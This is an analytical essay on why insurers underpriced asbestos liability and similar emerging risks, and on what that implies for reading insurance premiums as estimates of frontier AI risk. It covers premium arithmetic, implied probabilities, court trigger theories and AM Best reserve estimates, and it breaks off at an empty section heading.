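# How insurers mispriced emerging liabilities, and what that implies for insurance prices as estimates of frontier AI risk

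## What does an insurance premium say about a risk?

An insurance premium is a known sum that a policyholder pays now in exchange for the insurer's promise to pay a much larger one if certain losses occur. To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how likely those losses are and how much they would cost, and it loses its own money if the estimate is badly wrong.

Several writers have looked to insurers to estimate the chance that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) causes a catastrophe, which nobody else can estimate with much authority. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, attach probabilities and losses to written scenarios of AI disasters. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, stress that underwriters do this kind of work regularly and "with money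 on the line". Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, want AI developers to issue bonds whose price would reflect investors' view of the danger.

Insurance premiums are appealing as estimates of AI risk because an insurer profits from being right about a risk and, unlike an AI developer, has no product launch to defend. But insurers have several times charged a small fraction of what a new risk later cost them, as with asbestos injuries, cyberattack damage under ordinary property policies, and business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. How far to trust an early premium for AI depends partly on why those prices were wrong, which in turn depends on what goes into a premium.

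### How insurers build a premium

Most sellers know what a product cost them before they price it. Insurers do not, as Werner and Modlin point out in their actuarial textbook, because the cost of a policy emerges only after the sale. They have to estimate it. The textbook's basic equation is:

Premium = losses + claim-handling expenses + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

The losses term is the policy's expected loss, or average claim cost, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Everything the insurer charges above that is loading, which covers expenses, capital, uncertainty and profit.

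For common losses, the arithmetic is simple. In one of the textbook's examples, an insurer covers 2 million units, such as houses, and receives 100,000 claims averaging $3,000. The claim frequency is 5%, so the expected loss is $150 per unit. If the average premium is $200, the remaining $50 is the loading, and the loss ratio (claims cost divided by premium) is 75%. With that many claims, the insurer soon learns whether $150 was the right figure.

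Loading can be a much larger share of the premium when the insurer covers only large losses. Werner and Modlin also price a liability policy in which the customer pays the first $500,000 of each loss. The insurer expects to pay only $50,000 in losses above that level, but the premium is $308,824, about six times the expected loss, mostly because the insurer still handles every claim, including the small ones.

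Part of the loading is a charge for risk itself. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (CAS 1988) distinguishes two such charges. The charge for random variation, the ordinary chance that a year turns out worse than average, is included in the profit that investors require on their capital. The charge for systematic variation, where actual costs tend to differ from the estimates in one direction, is a separate contingency provision. Volatile losses are expensive to insure even when their average is low because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, they require insurers to hold larger capital buffers, and capital is scarce.

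Accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, requires the largest capital buffers. An insurer with 100 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance of a full loss in any year, has an expected annual loss of $10 million. If the losses are independent, six or more claims will arrive in fewer than one year in a thousand, so $60 million would nearly always be enough. If a single cause triggers all 100 policies together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. An insurer that wrongly assumes the losses are independent can estimate every individual probability correctly and still go bankrupt. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit accumulation loading in its schematic formula for pricing AI cover and describes it as the most uncertain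 term.

### Working back to a probability

An implied probability is the chance of a loss calculated from the premium, given assumptions about the loading and the size of the loss. Analysts did this for nuclear insurance premiums as early as 1981.

Suppose an insurer charges $30 million a year for a policy that pays up to $1 billion. The ratio of premium to limit, which insurers call the rate on line, is 3%. That is high by ordinary standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives typical rates of 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. If expenses take 15% of the premium, $25.5 million is left. If the insurer wants that to be twice the expected loss, to compensate it for the risk, the expected loss is $12.75 million. Dividing by the $1 billion limit gives an implied chance of a full loss of about 1.3% a year, or once in 78 years. If the insurer wants four times the expected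 loss, the implied chance is about 0.6% a year.

In general:

Implied probability = premium × (1 − expense share) ÷ (multiple × average size of a loss)

The average size of a loss matters as much as the multiple. If the average claim would use half the limit, the same premium implies twice the chance of a claim as it would if every claim used the full limit.

| Multiple of expected loss | Chance per year if every loss is $1 billion | Chance per year if the average loss is $500 million |
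|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

One premium is therefore compatible with probabilities that differ by a factor of six, and the table could have included a wider range. An expected loss of $12.75 million also fits a 12.75% yearly chance of a $100 million loss with no chance of anything worse. The premium alone cannot distinguish a likely smaller loss from an unlikely larger one. It also does not reflect losses above the limit, because the insurer pays at most $1 billion whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

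The 15% for expenses is a less troublesome assumption than the multiple, which is much harder to pin down. Sales commissions rise and fall with premium, although Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* notes that the costs of buildings and salaries do not. The best public evidence on the multiple comes from catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds collect a spread that works like a premium, but forfeit the money they put up if a defined disaster happens. *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*, from the news service Artemis, defines the multiple as the spread divided by the modelled expected loss. Artemis reported that outstanding bonds in late March 2026 paid an average spread of 5.34% against an expected loss of 2.33%. That is a multiple of 2.29, close to a historic low.

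Investors accept premiums of roughly twice the expected loss for well-studied natural hazards when cover is cheap. Reti and Weil give a historical range of about 2 to 5 times, with higher multiples for novel or poorly modelled risks. They add the multiple on top of the expected loss, so their 4 is a 5 by Artemis's definition. An insurer facing a new technology would probably want a multiple well above 2, so a given premium would imply a lower probability of loss.

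The multiple can also change while the hazard stays the same. Artemis reports that from one quarter-end to the next, the yield on outstanding bonds rose from 5.14% to 5.98% while their expected loss barely changed, from 2.39% to 2.45%. A reader who assumed a fixed multiple would have put the expected loss at about 2.8%. Competition can distort prices downward. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, expects insurers entering a new market to keep premiums low to win customers and collect data on losses.

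An outsider can work out what multiple of the expected loss a hurricane insurer charges, because modelling firms estimate the expected loss separately from the price. When a risk has no accepted model, an outsider can't tell from the premium alone how much reflects the expected loss and how much reflects the multiple. A high price may mean that the insurer thinks a loss is likely, or that it is very unsure how likely a loss is and charges extra for that uncertainty.

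### What the insurer has agreed to pay for

An implied probability refers only to losses that the insurer would have to pay, so the contract matters as much as the price.

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to other people. Its two main forms differ in their trigger, the event that must happen during the policy's term for the insurer to pay. Under an occurrence policy, the trigger is the harm itself, so the insurer pays however late the claim arrives. Under a claims-made policy, the trigger is the reporting of the claim. An insurer selling occurrence cover in 2011 therefore has to forecast claims that may not arrive until 2015, or 2050.

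Werner and Modlin show that underestimating the growth in claim costs causes a larger pricing error for an occurrence policy than for a claims-made policy. They assume that claims arrive evenly over five years and that costs grow by 5% a year, which gives a 2011 claims-made policy an expected loss of $1,050 and an occurrence policy one of $1,160. If costs instead grow by 7% a year, the claims-made estimate is 1.9% too low and the occurrence estimate is 6.1% too low. The occurrence error is about three times as large, and the gap would widen if claims took decades to arrive. Something similar happened in the 1960s and 1970s to insurers of doctors and other professionals, who took several years to notice that they were charging far too little. They introduced claims-made policies in response.

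A liability is long-tail when claims arrive years or decades after the policy is sold. The delay also raises the probability of loss that a given premium implies, because the insurer can invest the premium until it pays claims. If the insurer in the $1 billion example expected to pay after twenty years and to earn 4% a year until then, its $30 million premium would imply a 2.8% chance of a full loss, rather than the 1.3% from the simple calculation.

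The insurer also sets aside a reserve, which is money for claims it expects to pay on policies it has already sold, including claims that nobody has reported yet. Adding the reserve to what the insurer has already paid gives its estimate of the ultimate loss, the final cost of all claims from a source. For a long-tail line, this estimate stays uncertain for years. An early loss ratio may look healthy only because the insurer has underestimated the claims still to come, and the people who set the reserve may share the mistaken beliefs of the people who set the premium.

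Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so a policy's price can reflect the reinsurers' judgement as well as the insurer's. An insurer that sells the $1 billion policy and passes 90% of it to reinsurers can lose up to $100 million itself. Its price will probably follow what the reinsurers charge, and if many insurers rely on the same few reinsurers, their quotes are not independent estimates of the risk.

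A premium also depends on which causes of loss the policy covers. An exclusion removes a named cause. If the $1 billion policy excluded attacks on the power grid, for example, its 1.3% would leave those attacks out, and anyone who quoted that figure as the chance of a catastrophe would be understating it. Affirmative coverage explicitly includes a named risk, and the insurer charges for it.

Silent coverage lies between the two. The policy neither names the risk nor excludes it, and the insurer has usually charged nothing for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to "silent cyber", a phrase that came into use after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when companies claimed for cyber losses on policies written to cover other risks. The back-calculation doesn't work for silent coverage. The extra premium for the risk is zero, so the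 implied probability is zero, but nobody at the insurer believed that, because they had not considered the question. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' current exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, is silent.

### Mispricing and bad luck

A large loss does not prove that the premium was wrong, because an insurer that charges correctly for a 1.3% risk of a $1 billion loss will still pay out $1 billion in some years. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs, and the insurer must make that estimate before it takes on the risk. "Mispricing" is therefore best kept for a premium that was wrong given what the insurer could have known when setting it. Later events can show that the estimate was poor only if they reveal something about the evidence available at the time.

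Even a decade of profit is weak evidence that an insurer has priced a rare loss correctly. Suppose the insurer in the example puts the yearly chance of a full loss at 1.3% when it is really 5.1%, and so charges a quarter of what it should. It still has a 59% chance of paying no claims over ten years, compared with 88% if its estimate had been right. Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. Their average realised loss has been 0.84% a year, Artemis reported, which is well below the expected loss in the models. The models may be too pessimistic, but US hurricanes account for about three-quarters of the exposure, so slightly fewer storms than expected could explain the gap just as well.

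Loss ratios have the same ambiguity. Trout puts the usual target at 40% to 60% and treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of either underpricing or unexpectedly high claims. Telling those apart takes evidence from when the policy was sold, such as medical publications, the cost of earlier incidents, and court rulings on similar policy wording.

Such evidence can point to different failures. Sometimes nobody at the insurer had thought of the risk, so the premium contained no estimate of it. Sometimes underwriters knew about the risk but misjudged its frequency or cost. And sometimes they understood the risk well enough, but a court or legislature gave the contract a meaning they had not expected. CAS lists the judicial environment and changes in legislation among the things an actuary should consider in setting a rate, so whether a legal surprise was just bad luck depends on whether the particular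 ruling was foreseeable.

The asbestos, cyber and pandemic losses involved these failures in different proportions, and they emerged at different speeds. Only the asbestos losses were long-tail in the strict sense, because the diseases take decades to appear. The NotPetya cyberattack did its damage within days, and the pandemic closures came within weeks of the first outbreaks, but the disputes over who owed what took years. The drug company Merck settled with its insurers over NotPetya only in January 2024. A claims-made policy would have shortened the wait for asbestos claims, but it would not have resolved a disagreement between a factory owner and an insurer about what a clause meant.

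The cases all involved new risks and correlated losses. Insurers had little claims history from which to estimate an expected loss, and their calculations often left the risk out entirely. Errors about house fires cancel out across thousands of policies, but these errors did not, because every policy had the same omission and a single cause exposed it in all of them.

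## Why did insurers charge so little for asbestos liability?

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into pipe insulation, roofing, brake linings and fireproof cloth for much of the twentieth century. People who inhale the fibres can develop asbestosis (progressive scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen). Asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear, and the cancers can take longer.

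Workers made sick by asbestos sued its manufacturers in large numbers from the 1970s, and the manufacturers passed the claims to their liability insurers. The insurers eventually owed tens of billions of dollars, much of it on policies they had sold decades earlier. Yet life insurers were turning asbestos workers away in 1918, and doctors had described asbestosis in the 1920s.

### What the policies promised

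In the decades after the Second World War, US manufacturers usually bought comprehensive general liability policies, which covered most of what a business might owe to people it injured. Some of the best-documented policies belonged to the Keene Corporation. Keene and its predecessors made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972, and four insurers covered Keene between 1961 and 1980. The terms of their policies appear in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

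The insurers agreed to pay "all sums" that Keene became legally obliged to pay as damages for bodily injury, which was defined to include sickness and disease. They also agreed to defend Keene against lawsuits, even groundless ones. These were occurrence policies, so each covered injuries that happened during its term, however late the claim. Most of the policies mentioned injury from continuing exposure to harmful conditions, so the insurers had evidently thought about injuries that build up slowly, but they had not written a rule for an injury that builds up over several policy periods.

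A boiler explosion injures people on one day and falls under one policy. An insulation worker, however, might inhale asbestos dust in the 1950s, suffer lung scarring through the 1960s and learn of the disease in the 1980s. The manufacturer could have had a different insurer at each stage.

Insurers usually charged for product liability at a rate per thousand dollars of sales. For accidents on the customer's premises or during its work, they used measures such as payroll or floor area. They could also adjust the premium for the customer's past claims. Sales and payroll are a reasonable guide to how many people a business will injure this year, but a poor guide to how many will fall ill in thirty years. Past claims were misleading, because a company could sell asbestos insulation for twenty years and still look safe to insure. Few of the people who had inhaled the dust had fallen ill by then,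 and fewer had sued.

Some of the cover also had no overall limit. According to *Asbestos* (2002), an article by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, the policies capped total payments for injuries from finished products, but generally not for injuries from the policyholder's premises and operations. Many manufacturers owned subsidiaries that installed asbestos. When these manufacturers had used up their product cover, they argued that their remaining claims came under "operations" because workers had inhaled the dust during installation.

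An insurer can owe far more for operations claims than for product claims. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per occurrence, with a $1 million total limit on product claims, and 1,000 workers each have a claim for $60,000. The insurer pays $1 million if these are product claims, but $60 million if they are operations claims and a court treats each worker's injury as a separate occurrence. Insurers were slow to anticipate this. *Impact of Current Tort Environment on Asbestos Reserves* (Biggs, 2010) reports that as late as 2001, Milliman's estimate of the industry's losses assumed that claims outside the product cover would be insignificant.

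### What doctors and life insurers knew

Life insurers were wary of covering asbestos workers before doctors had a clear account of the disease. Hoffman (1918) noted in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined these workers because of the "assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry". But Prudential, a large life insurer for which Frederick Hoffman analysed death claims, had recorded only 13 deaths of asbestos workers from 1907 to 1914, three of them from tuberculosis. He considered the numbers too small for definite conclusions.

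Hoffman's most striking evidence came from a British government inspector, who had found five deaths from phthisis, a wasting disease of the lungs, in five years among fewer than 40 workers at an asbestos-weaving factory. That is more than 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with the 1.6 per 1,000 that Hoffman gives for men in England and Wales. The inspector visited the factory because of reports of the deaths, so the comparison probably exaggerates the danger, but it was a good reason to look further. Hoffman also wrote that every American life insurer considered flint workers, who breathed another mineral dust, uninsurable. Insurers probably saw refusing asbestos workers as a natural extension of that policy.

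The medical evidence grew over the next two decades, as Judge Wisdom (1973) recounted in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, a federal appeals court decision in the case of Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker. In 1924, an English doctor reported asbestosis in a textile worker who had spent twenty years in the trade. The first official US compensation claim linked to asbestos followed in 1927. By 1934, doctors had reported cases among American insulation workers, and in 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the danger in textile factories. An expert witness for the manufacturers agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

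Some evidence was also reassuring. In 1945, researchers surveyed insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer to appear. The researchers warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced considerably more disease.

Life insurers heard a similar argument twelve years later. In a talk printed in the proceedings of the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957), Kenneth Smith, medical director of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, told underwriters that asbestos work did not shorten workers' lives. Of 708 employees X-rayed at an asbestos mill, he said, only seven definitely had asbestosis. But only 204 had more than ten years' service, and Smith acknowledged that nobody in the group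 had developed visible asbestosis in under twenty years. Most of the employees had not worked there long enough to be sick. A survey of current employees also misses anyone who has left because of illness.

Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, largely avoided the problem by studying a trade union instead of a workplace. Selikoff (1964) drew on the 1,522 members of two insulation workers' locals in New York and Newark, many of whom had spent decades in the trade. Selikoff and colleagues (1965) reported evidence of asbestosis in almost half of the men they examined, and abnormal lungs in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience.

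In 1940, an underwriter could have learned from the medical literature that asbestos dust caused a serious disease, mainly in factories. By 1965, the literature also showed that about half of the people who installed asbestos had signs of the disease. The second finding was much more alarming for a manufacturer's insurers, because most of the people at risk were users of the product, not the company's employees.

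### Why life insurers acted and liability insurers did not

Life insurers had better information about workers' health than liability insurers did, and they got it in the ordinary course of business. *Causes of Death, by Occupation* (Dublin, 1917) described how companies that sold small life policies to wage earners paid many death claims and kept detailed records of each person's occupation and cause of death. An excess of deaths in one trade would eventually appear in those records. A liability insurer had no such records. Its customer was a manufacturer, but the sick workers were mostly employees of building contractors and shipyards, so it would learn about them only if they sued.

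The two kinds of insurer were also exposed to different risks. A life insurer pays when the policyholder dies, whoever is to blame, but a liability insurer pays only if the worker develops the disease, sues the manufacturer and wins or settles. Before the 1970s, the usual remedy for a sick worker was workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits without proof of fault and generally prevents employees from suing their employer. Workers could still sue the manufacturer, but few did so successfully.

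The share of sick workers who win compensation could matter more than the medical evidence. Suppose 1,000 insulation workers use a manufacturer's products and half develop asbestosis. If one in 500 of the sick workers wins $80,000, about what the jury awarded in Borel's case, the manufacturer owes $80,000 in total. If half of them win that amount, it owes $20 million, which is 250 times as much for the same number of sick workers.

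A liability underwriter in 1955 could therefore have known that asbestos was dangerous and still have thought a manufacturer would be cheap to insure. The court records contain no evidence that underwriters reasoned this way. They may just as easily have treated asbestos makers like other manufacturers and never considered asbestos disease.

Life insurers could also act more easily. They could decline a small group of applicants without estimating their risk of death, and they lost little business by it. A liability insurer that refused to cover asbestos disease risked losing a large industrial customer to a competitor. To keep the customer at a fair price, it had to estimate the cost of a type of lawsuit that had hardly begun.

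Ignorance of the medical facts is a weaker excuse for insurers that sold both life and liability cover. Travelers, an insurance group based in Hartford, belonged to the life underwriters' association that heard Smith's talk, and Travelers Indemnity of Rhode Island was later a defendant in a dispute over asbestos liability cover. It is not known whether the life insurance staff ever discussed asbestos with the liability staff.

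Life underwriters' caution in 1918 did not guarantee that they would keep charging for the risk, so the contrast between the two branches should not be overstated. At the meeting where Smith spoke, they also held a panel on reducing or eliminating their surcharges for dangerous occupations.

### How manufacturers became liable

For most of the period when manufacturers sold asbestos insulation, an injured user generally had to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, meaning it had not taken reasonable care. In the mid-1960s the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, set out a rule of strict product liability in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under this rule, a company that sells an unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the harm the product causes, even if the company took all possible care. Texas adopted the rule in 1967.

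Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He told the court that he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of a day, and that he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers in October 1969 and died before the trial. Four settled, the judge removed another from the case, and the jury found the other six strictly liable and set the damages at $79,436.

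The appeals court upheld the verdict in September 1973. Judge Wisdom reasoned that the lack of an adequate warning could by itself make a product unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee, but the court held it to the standard of an expert, who should follow the scientific literature and test the product. None of the manufacturers had tested how their insulation affected the workers who used it. Three of them pointed out that they had put warning labels on their packages in 1964 or 1966. Wisdom dismissed the labels' advice to avoid breathing the dust as "black humor", because the workers had no way to avoid breathing it.

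Three features of the decision made it expensive for insurers:

- **Contributory negligence:** The jury found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which would have defeated an ordinary negligence claim in Texas at the time. Under strict liability, that kind of carelessness was no defence.
- **Shared causes:** Nobody could tell which manufacturer's dust had made Borel ill. The court let him recover the full amount from any of the six, so a company that had supplied a small part of the dust could owe all of the damages.
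- **Late discovery:** The time limit for suing did not start until Borel could have known about his disease. Without that rule, many workers would have lost the right to sue before they had any symptoms.

Johns-Manville's troubles began with the *Borel* decision, according to an article on the company's bankruptcy in the AEI Journal on Government and Society. By 1981, plaintiffs had named Keene in more than 6,000 lawsuits.

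### Which year's policy pays?

Once manufacturers were liable, they had to establish which of their old policies covered the claims. The policies covered bodily injury only if it happened during the policy period. Courts disagreed about when an asbestos injury happens, and three main theories of what triggers coverage emerged.

Under the exposure theory, the injury happens when the worker inhales the fibres. The Sixth Circuit adopted this view in *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980) and divided the cost among insurers by their share of the years of exposure. The manufacturer paid the share for any years it was uninsured. Under the manifestation theory, the injury happens when the disease becomes apparent, so only the policy in force at that time pays. A federal court in Massachusetts took this approach in 1981.

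Under the continuous theory, which the D.C. Circuit adopted for Keene in the same year, the injury lasts from the first inhalation until the disease becomes apparent. Every policy in force during those years is triggered, and each insurer is liable for the whole claim up to its policy's limit. The manufacturer chooses one policy to pay the claim, and that insurer can seek contributions from the others. The manufacturer can't combine the limits of several policies for one worker's injury.

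Suppose a worker inhales a manufacturer's asbestos from 1950 through 1969, and doctors diagnose asbestosis in 1985. The manufacturer owes the worker $400,000. It had no insurance before 1955. It then bought annual policies, each with a $500,000 limit, from Insurer A for 1955 through 1964 and from Insurer B for 1965 through 1979. From 1980, it could buy only policies that excluded asbestos.

| Theory | Policies that respond | Insurer A pays | Insurer B pays | Manufacturer pays |
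|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, divided by years | 1955–1969 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Manifestation | None, because the 1985 policy excludes asbestos | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Continuous, as in *Keene* | 1955–1979 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Continuous, divided by years | 1955–1979 | $133,000 | $200,000 | $67,000 |

The *Keene* row assumes that one insurer pays the manufacturer in full and the two insurers then split the cost equally. The last row follows Judge Patricia Wald, who agreed with her colleagues about the trigger but wanted manufacturers to pay for years in which they had chosen not to buy insurance. That row leaves out the years after 1979, when the manufacturer could no longer buy the cover.

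Under the manifestation theory, the date of diagnosis determines which policy, if any, pays. If doctors had diagnosed the same worker in 1975, Insurer B's policy for that year would have paid the entire $400,000. The D.C. Circuit rejected the theory largely because it would have let insurers escape liability. They had stopped selling adequate asbestos cover in about 1976, when thousands of workers had already inhaled the dust but were not yet ill. The court said Keene had bought certainty, and could reasonably expect its policies to cover an injury it could not have known about when it bought them. The court rejected exposure as the only trigger for a similar reason, since a manufacturer would then have no cover for diseases that had started, unnoticed, before it first bought insurance.

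For someone pricing a policy in 1955, the choice of theory mattered as much as the medical facts. If the manufacturer in the example had bought only the 1955 policy, Insurer A would owe one-twentieth of the claim, or $20,000, if the court divided the cost by years of exposure, but all $400,000 under *Keene*. Hartford, one of Keene's insurers, objected that this made one year of insurance as good as several. The court replied that a company with more years of cover would have more of its injuries insured. It added that a company with several policies could collect under only one for each injury, even though it had paid for them all.

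Three of Keene's insurers argued for the manifestation theory, while Hartford argued for the exposure theory. Hartford had covered Keene from 1971 to 1974, and Keene stopped making asbestos insulation in 1972, so Hartford's share of the exposure years would have been small. Wald observed that insurers' positions often depended on their financial interests in each case. Underwriters had probably not settled on a theory when they sold the policies, and they could not have calculated an accurate premium without one.

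### What did insurers actually charge?

The published court decisions do not show why insurers charged so little. The D.C. Circuit lists the dates and wording of Keene's policies from 1961 to 1980, but not their premiums. *Borel* and the other rulings on asbestos cover are no more helpful. The policies were part of the court record in Keene's case, so some premiums may survive in archives.

Without a premium, we cannot work back to an implied probability, as we could for a catastrophe bond. Even a known general liability premium would be hard to interpret, because the policy covered everything from falls on the factory floor to defective products, with no separate price for asbestos disease. If an asbestos manufacturer paid $100,000 a year, an outsider could not tell whether the insurer had included $50,000 for lung disease or nothing.

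The evidence that insurers charged too little is therefore indirect, and comes from the terms they offered and when they changed them. Four insurers sold policies to Keene over nearly two decades, and according to the court the policies were identical in all relevant respects. Aetna began covering the company in 1968 and Hartford in 1971, both after Selikoff's results were public, and neither excluded asbestos-related disease. In 1976 Liberty Mutual introduced large deductibles (the amounts a customer pays before the insurer does) and fees for handling asbestos claims. By the early 1980s some insurers were excluding claims that alleged asbestos exposure, as in the $52 million of liability cover from 1981 and 1982 that Judge Stapleton described in a case about the manufacturer AstenJohnson.

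The terms of Keene's insurance thus changed three years after *Borel* and eleven years after Selikoff's 1965 paper, which suggests that insurers responded to lawsuits and not to medical research. By the time the lawsuits arrived, insurers had already sold most of the occurrence policies that covered them. This weakens the defence that insurers could wait for lawsuits because they pay for lawsuits rather than diseases.

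### Did the courts change the rules?

Insurers could argue that their premiums were fair under the law of the time, and that judges later imposed liabilities nobody had agreed to. If so, the asbestos losses would reflect legal bad luck rather than mispricing. The argument has to hold for two separate changes, one in what manufacturers owed workers and one in what insurers owed manufacturers.

After Texas adopted strict liability in 1967, a lawyer could have built a case very like *Borel* from published decisions and Selikoff's research. Most of the other law it needed was already in place. In 1949 the US Supreme Court had allowed a worker to sue over a lung disease discovered late, and since 1952 Texas had allowed plaintiffs to recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel* accepted that applying strict liability to an occupational disease was new,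 but insisted that "the underlying principle is ancient", because people had long been liable for foreseeable harm caused by their own negligence. The jury also found four of the six manufacturers negligent under that older standard.

Later courts also did not automatically hold manufacturers liable for dangers that nobody could have discovered. In *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982), the Fifth Circuit stopped other workers from relying on *Borel* instead of proving their own cases. One reason, according to the legal summary site Casebriefs, was that the *Borel* verdict had not established when the duty to warn began. In 1991, California's highest court ruled that a manufacturer could defeat a failure-to-warn claim by showing that scientists had not known of the risk when it made the product (Los Angeles Times, *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield*, 1991).

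Still, *Borel* would have been harder to predict in 1960 than it looks in hindsight. The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham argues that insurers, lawyers and law professors all failed to predict the major shifts in liability law, according to a Jotwell review of his work. If the whole legal profession missed the change, it is hard to blame underwriters for estimating the risk too low. But that is a weaker excuse for selling cover with no time limit, and sometimes no total limit, on the assumption that the law would stay the same.

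The insurers' argument is stronger for the second change. The D.C. Circuit admitted that neither earlier cases nor the policy wording led directly to an answer, and Wald said any solution required a "leap of logic". The court made each insurer potentially liable for an entire disease, including parts that developed when Keene had no insurance. It also treated some differences in wording as unimportant. Keene's policies from 1961 to 1964 applied to occurrences or accidents during the policy period, which sounds much more like exposure than a disease appearing twenty years later. Biggs includes full liability for each triggered policy among the court decisions that expanded insurers' obligations.

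The rulings against manufacturers and insurers also seem inconsistent. In *Borel*, the manufacturers lost because they should have recognised the danger as early as the 1930s. In *Keene*, the insurers lost partly because Keene, when it bought the policies, could not have known about the latent injuries of people who used its products. The court remarked that the general danger was not fully recognised until the late 1960s or early 1970s. The rulings can be reconciled, since a company can be careless about a risk without expecting a particular injury. But an insurer could fairly complain that the courts had judged the same state of knowledge by two different standards, and that it had lost under both.

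Even so, once manufacturers were liable, insurers would likely have had to pay under any of the theories, whatever the ruling in *Keene*. The exposure theory also made insurers pay under policies from the 1950s and 1960s for diseases that appeared decades later. The manifestation theory would have spared many of the older policies, but it would have put the full cost of each disease on whichever insurer was covering the manufacturer when the disease appeared. The insurers had promised to pay for "disease" and had no agreed way to limit how much of its cost fell on each policy, so the courts determined how much insurers owed and which of them paid.

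Whether insurers charged too little depends mainly on when they set the premiums. In the early 1950s, an underwriter had good evidence that asbestos caused disease, but conflicting evidence about insulation workers and little reason to expect them to win lawsuits against manufacturers. A low premium was defensible then, although it was reckless to offer open-ended cover for a product known to cause disease years after exposure. By the late 1960s, there was strong evidence of widespread disease among users, and strict liability was spreading. An insurer that still sold the same cover without an exclusion or a specific charge was ignoring evidence available in the medical literature.

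Better pricing in 1968 would have come too late for much of the damage. Insurers could raise premiums or add exclusions on new policies, but they could not change those they had sold in the 1950s and early 1960s. According to Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene*, the continuous trigger let manufacturers claim on long-expired policies, and many of the workers whose claims would fall on those policies had not yet developed symptoms.

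## Why did estimates of the asbestos bill keep rising for decades?

By the early 1980s, insurers knew that asbestos made people ill, that courts would hold manufacturers liable, and that claims would fall on policies from decades earlier. But their estimates of what those claims would cost stayed too low for another thirty years or more.

The clearest public record comes from AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers. It estimates the US insurance industry's ultimate loss from asbestos, after subtracting what insurers recover from reinsurers. The last column of the table shows how much of that loss insurers had already paid in claims or set aside in reserves.

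| Year of estimate | AM Best's estimate of the ultimate loss | Already paid or reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion | – |
| 2001 | $65 billion | $32 billion |
| 2009 | $75 billion | $68 billion |
| 2012 | $85 billion | $74 billion |
| 2016 | $100 billion | almost $85 billion |
| 2025 | $100 billion | about $97 billion |

These figures add up dollars paid in different years without adjusting for inflation. They are also undiscounted, which means they do not deduct what insurers will earn by investing the money before they pay it out. Inflation does not explain the increase, because US consumer prices rose by about half between 1997 and 2016 while the estimate rose by 150%, and a forecast of future payments should already allow for rising costs.

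News reports often quote a larger figure that combines asbestos with environmental claims, which are mostly for cleaning up pollution. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, from December 2025, puts the combined total at $146 billion, of which $46 billion is environmental. Combining the two hides much of the error. In 2009, AM Best raised its asbestos estimate by $10 billion and cut its pollution estimate by $14 billion, so the total fell.

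AM Best tended to raise its asbestos estimate when the losses insurers had recorded approached or passed it. By the end of 2009, insurers had recorded $68.2 billion, more than AM Best had previously expected them to pay in total (Altonji, 2010, *Asbestos and Pollution*). They had recorded $74 billion when AM Best raised its estimate from $75 billion to $85 billion (Canadian Underwriter, 2012, *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion*). They had recorded almost $85 billion when it raised the estimate to $100 billion. AM Best was probably following insurers' accounts as much as forecasting them.

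Insurers' recorded losses are now close to the estimate again. In 2024, insurers paid $1.8 billion in asbestos claims, but their reserves fell by only $0.3 billion, to $14.5 billion, because they added $1.5 billion for claims they had not expected to pay. That addition was 37% larger than in 2023. At that rate, total recorded losses will reach $100 billion around the end of 2026. S&P Global Market Intelligence, which counts the losses differently, found a similar increase of 29%, according to Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). Travelers added another $277 million to its reserves in the third quarter of 2025.

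### How actuaries forecast the claims

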